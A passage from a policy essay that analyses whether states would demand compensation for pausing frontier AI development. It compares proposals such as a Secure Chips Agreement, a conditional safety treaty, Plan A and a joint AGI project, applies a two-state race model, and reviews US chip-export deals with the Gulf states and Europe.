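Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An international agency would set safety standards for the most powerful AI systems and check whether each state's regulation met them. Member states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not passed the check. A state that failed could qualify later by improving its regulation. The agency would also promote access to AI and the sharing of its benefits.

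Because the agreement distributes benefits by rule, it offers little to a state that only pretends to want advanced AI. Evasion is a likelier problem. Belfield expects large chip importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent being cut off. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and attempts to build independent supply chains. In 2024 he thought smuggling was small in scale and an independent supply chain was years or decades away.

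A state's bargaining position would depend heavily on whether China joined. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely be made up of American allies, without China. A state that failed its inspection could then turn to Chinese suppliers, or say that it might, much as Saudi Arabia did when it negotiated over reactors. The MIRI draft would largely remove this option, because the United States and China would both refuse to sell. An agreement that included both countries would therefore face fewer demands backed by such threats, even if it offered outsiders less.

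A state would give up less under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Developers could still train models using more than a set amount of computing power if they accepted audits of the model, its security and the organisation's management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause a project if it judged the risk unacceptable. A state that kept the right to build under supervision would have less reason to ask for compensation at the outset.

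A state might ask for compensation later, when the institutes halted a project that had already cost billions. If the treaty compensated states for halted projects, governments would have some reason to start risky ones, much as paying firms to cut pollution can attract new polluters. Paying only for projects already under way when the treaty was signed would avoid this, although states could still rush to start projects before then.

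Scholefield and colleagues also show that researchers disagree widely on which projects an agreement should cover. The limits in other proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Most proposals would revise the limit as training became more efficient, and one would do so at least once a year. Each time the limit was lowered, more states could threaten to exceed it, and states that had signed under the old limit would have an argument for renegotiating their terms.

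### A share of the wealth

Plan A is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation for governments. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and jointly raise the permitted level of AI capability. Other countries join later and have little say in decisions. They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth the systems create.

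Alexander calls these benefits "a nice gesture" but not strictly necessary, because he thinks no other country can do much with AI. That assumption is doubtful over the period the plan covers. He also warns that chips and training methods will keep improving until academic hardware might be enough to train a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as peripheral when they are central to the problem.

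If other countries do have bargaining power, much depends on how the wealth is divided. In Plan A, each citizen receives an annual payment that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy", but it shows how much might be at stake. For a country of 10 million people, even 1 per cent of the 2035 payment per person would come to $160 billion a year. Governments would argue hard over much smaller differences, and could do so without threatening to build anything.

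A share based on population would give no state a reason to buy chips. Basing the share instead on the computing power each state surrendered would encourage states to buy chips before the count, as some refrigerant factories increased production in the years used to set their baseline. It would also look unfair to states that had never bought chips.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project to build AI that matches human abilities. Members would invest in it, receive shares of the returns and ban the most advanced AI training elsewhere. Non-members in good standing would also receive shares, and all other countries would lose AI-related trade. Investors would get votes in proportion to their shares, so a state could gain influence by contributing money instead of making threats.

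The founding members, however, would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. France, the home of Mistral, is not on the list, but it could ask for the same status as Germany without threatening anybody. Few other countries could become essential to the chip industry quickly enough to imitate the four chipmaking members, so this proposal would probably produce more complaints than new projects.

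Some benefit sharing has purposes other than securing restraint. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines the term as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It lists three motives: economic development, technological self-determination in poorer countries, and geopolitical aims such as partnerships on AI governance. Giving a poor country AI access as development aid gives other states no reason to think that threats are rewarded. But a donor that gives such aid for humanitarian reasons may be reluctant to withdraw it when the recipient breaks the rules, which would make the aid a weak reward for restraint.

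The table below shows the response that each set of terms seems most likely to invite.

| Proposal | Main benefit | Condition | Likeliest response by third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Permission to own chips; for a few, a council seat | Inspection; for a seat, leverage over AI | Real data centres, built early to win a seat |
| Belfield | Advanced chips | Regulation that meets the standards | Turning to other suppliers, or threatening to |
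| Scholefield and colleagues | Freedom to build under supervision | Audits | Claims for halted projects |
| Plan A, in Astral Codex Ten | Data centres, AI access and a share of wealth | Following the rules | Equal-terms demands over shares |
| Forethought | Shares in a joint project | Investment or good standing | Requests for founders' terms |

### Whether states would pause without payment

States would not need this compensation if they each had enough reason to pause anyway. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. If losing control of the technology would be worse than losing the race, racing may not always be a state's best choice. Critics often assume that it is, whatever other states do.

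The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if both benefit equally. In a catastrophe, each state loses C.

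If the leader pauses, the laggard will pause too only if C is large enough. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, the condition is roughly

C ≥ 5.18WP − 1

where P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Suppose the winner takes everything. If the two are level, P is 0.5 and C must be at least 1.6, so each state has to think that a catastrophe would be considerably worse than winning would be good. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the laggard will pause only if C is at least about 3.7.

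In the second case, the leader pauses once C reaches about 1, even if the laggard races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and gains little by taking the risk. For values of C between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This outcome is the most relevant one for compensation, because the laggard really would build without payment.

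A pause becomes easier when states fear catastrophe more, gain less of an advantage from winning, or are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the threshold for two evenly matched states from 1.6 to about 0.8. Even then, the two may need to trust each other, because a state that would join a mutual pause may still race if it expects its rival to.

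Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of a catastrophe is growing. They cite an open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government's estimate of C exceeds 3.7, or even 1.6, and a government can sign a declaration without giving anything up.

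The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its model has only two states, each making one choice. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more competitors. The self-interest argument is therefore strongest for an agreement between two governments that both greatly fear a catastrophe, and weaker for one among many governments with different views of the danger.

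### What a lagging state would want

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much a laggard would have to be paid to pause. Suppose again that the winner takes everything and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance from 10 to 33 per cent by racing. If C is 1, racing is worth about 0.23 to the laggard and pausing is worth 0.10, so it would need a payment of about 0.13 to pause. Paying it to pause would be an exchange in Oye's sense.

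If C were 5, the laggard would pause without payment, and demanding payment would be extortion. But C is a belief that the payer cannot observe, so a government that privately fears a catastrophe could claim that the danger is exaggerated and ask for the 0.13 anyway. It might need only to appear unafraid of the weapon, whereas a pretender in the nuclear case has to appear to want one. A minister can appear unafraid in a speech without breaking any rule or admitting to a secret plan. The pretence would still fail if the country plainly lacked the chips and engineers to race.

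Each smaller state would cost less to pay than a stronger one, but paying several could be expensive. A laggard with only a 1 per cent chance of winning could raise that chance to about 4 per cent by racing against a leader that paused. It would pause without payment only if C were above about 4.1, but if C were 1, a payment of 0.02 would be enough. Paying ten such states would cost about 0.20, more than paying the single stronger laggard. This total is approximate because ten states racing at once would also change one another's chances.

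Some states behind the leader would lose little or nothing by pausing. In Plan A, China accepts the agreement partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. A country with no realistic prospect of building advanced AI would also give up little, and it may be glad that others have stopped. States between these positions would have the strongest claims to compensation, because they had begun to invest and would have to abandon a project that might have succeeded.

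Several such states could also work together. A blueprint for multinational AI development from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that mid-sized powers could probably pool enough computing to produce frontier models within a few years, although they would need to invest much more to keep up. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure exaggerates these countries' strength, because it includes people who have moved to America and may not want to return. Still, a joint European and Asian project would be a much more believable competitor than any one of its members. The members could sincerely intend to build AI, and the project could also get them better terms in a later agreement.

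Sharing benefits by rule could reduce the need for separate bargains. If the leader promised every other state 0.3 after a safe win, W would fall to 0.7, and the stronger laggard would pause at a C of about 2.3 instead of 3.7. If the leader promised the 0.3 only to states that had paused, pausing would be worth 0.37 to the laggard and racing at most 0.28. The laggard would then pause even if it did not fear a catastrophe, and it would gain nothing by understating its fear.

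This promise is weak because the leader would have to pay after it had won, when the laggard could no longer threaten to compete. Libya's complaint that it never received what it was owed for disarming gives other governments a reason to want payment earlier. Data centres on their own territory, as in Plan A, would be one such early payment, but a state that left the agreement could seize the chips inside. Scher and colleagues similarly worry that a country might join, build up an industry with transferred chip-making equipment and then withdraw. Their draft therefore requires the council's unanimous approval before anyone transfers such equipment, even to a member.

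### What states have gained in deals over chips

The nearest precedents are deals over access to American chips, though these did not reward states for restraint in building AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Biden administration extended its limits on advanced chip exports beyond China, including to some countries in the Middle East, while also approving a deal between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading technology company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and agreed to remove it.

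G42 therefore gained better access to American technology by giving up a Chinese supplier. It had formed its Chinese ties before Washington restricted chip sales to the region, so it probably did not intend at the time to trade them away. Another government could still learn that ties to a Chinese supplier give it leverage in negotiations with Washington. Signing a contract with Huawei is much easier than building a competitive AI model, and a state can announce that it is considering a contract without buying anything.

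The Gulf states could offer energy and capital as well as a change of supplier. The Carnegie Endowment reported in June 2026 that they were using both to attract AI developers, while limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were making it harder to build in the United States. American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year. A country with a Chinese contract but no spare electricity or investment fund could not expect the same terms, just as Pakistan could not match the market that helped India win its nuclear exemption.

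In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300s. The identical limits suggest that the US government wanted to treat the two neighbours alike, but they do not show that either country had demanded equal treatment. Both governments had been negotiating for chips for some time.

Europe provides clearer evidence of a demand for equal terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, but exempted 18 allies, including ten of the European Union's 27 members. The European Commission objected, and Poland, which was not exempt, complained strongly. Both wanted the access that other allies had, and neither threatened to build dangerous AI or turn to China to get it. The Trump administration withdrew the rule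 in May, before the limits took effect, partly on the grounds that it would reduce dozens of countries to second-tier status.

These cases suggest that states quickly notice differences in access to AI technology and openly object to them. They give no evidence that a state would start a dangerous project in order to be paid to stop, because nobody has yet made such a payment. But they affect what a later agreement would have to offer, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia would each probably expect any compensation the other received.
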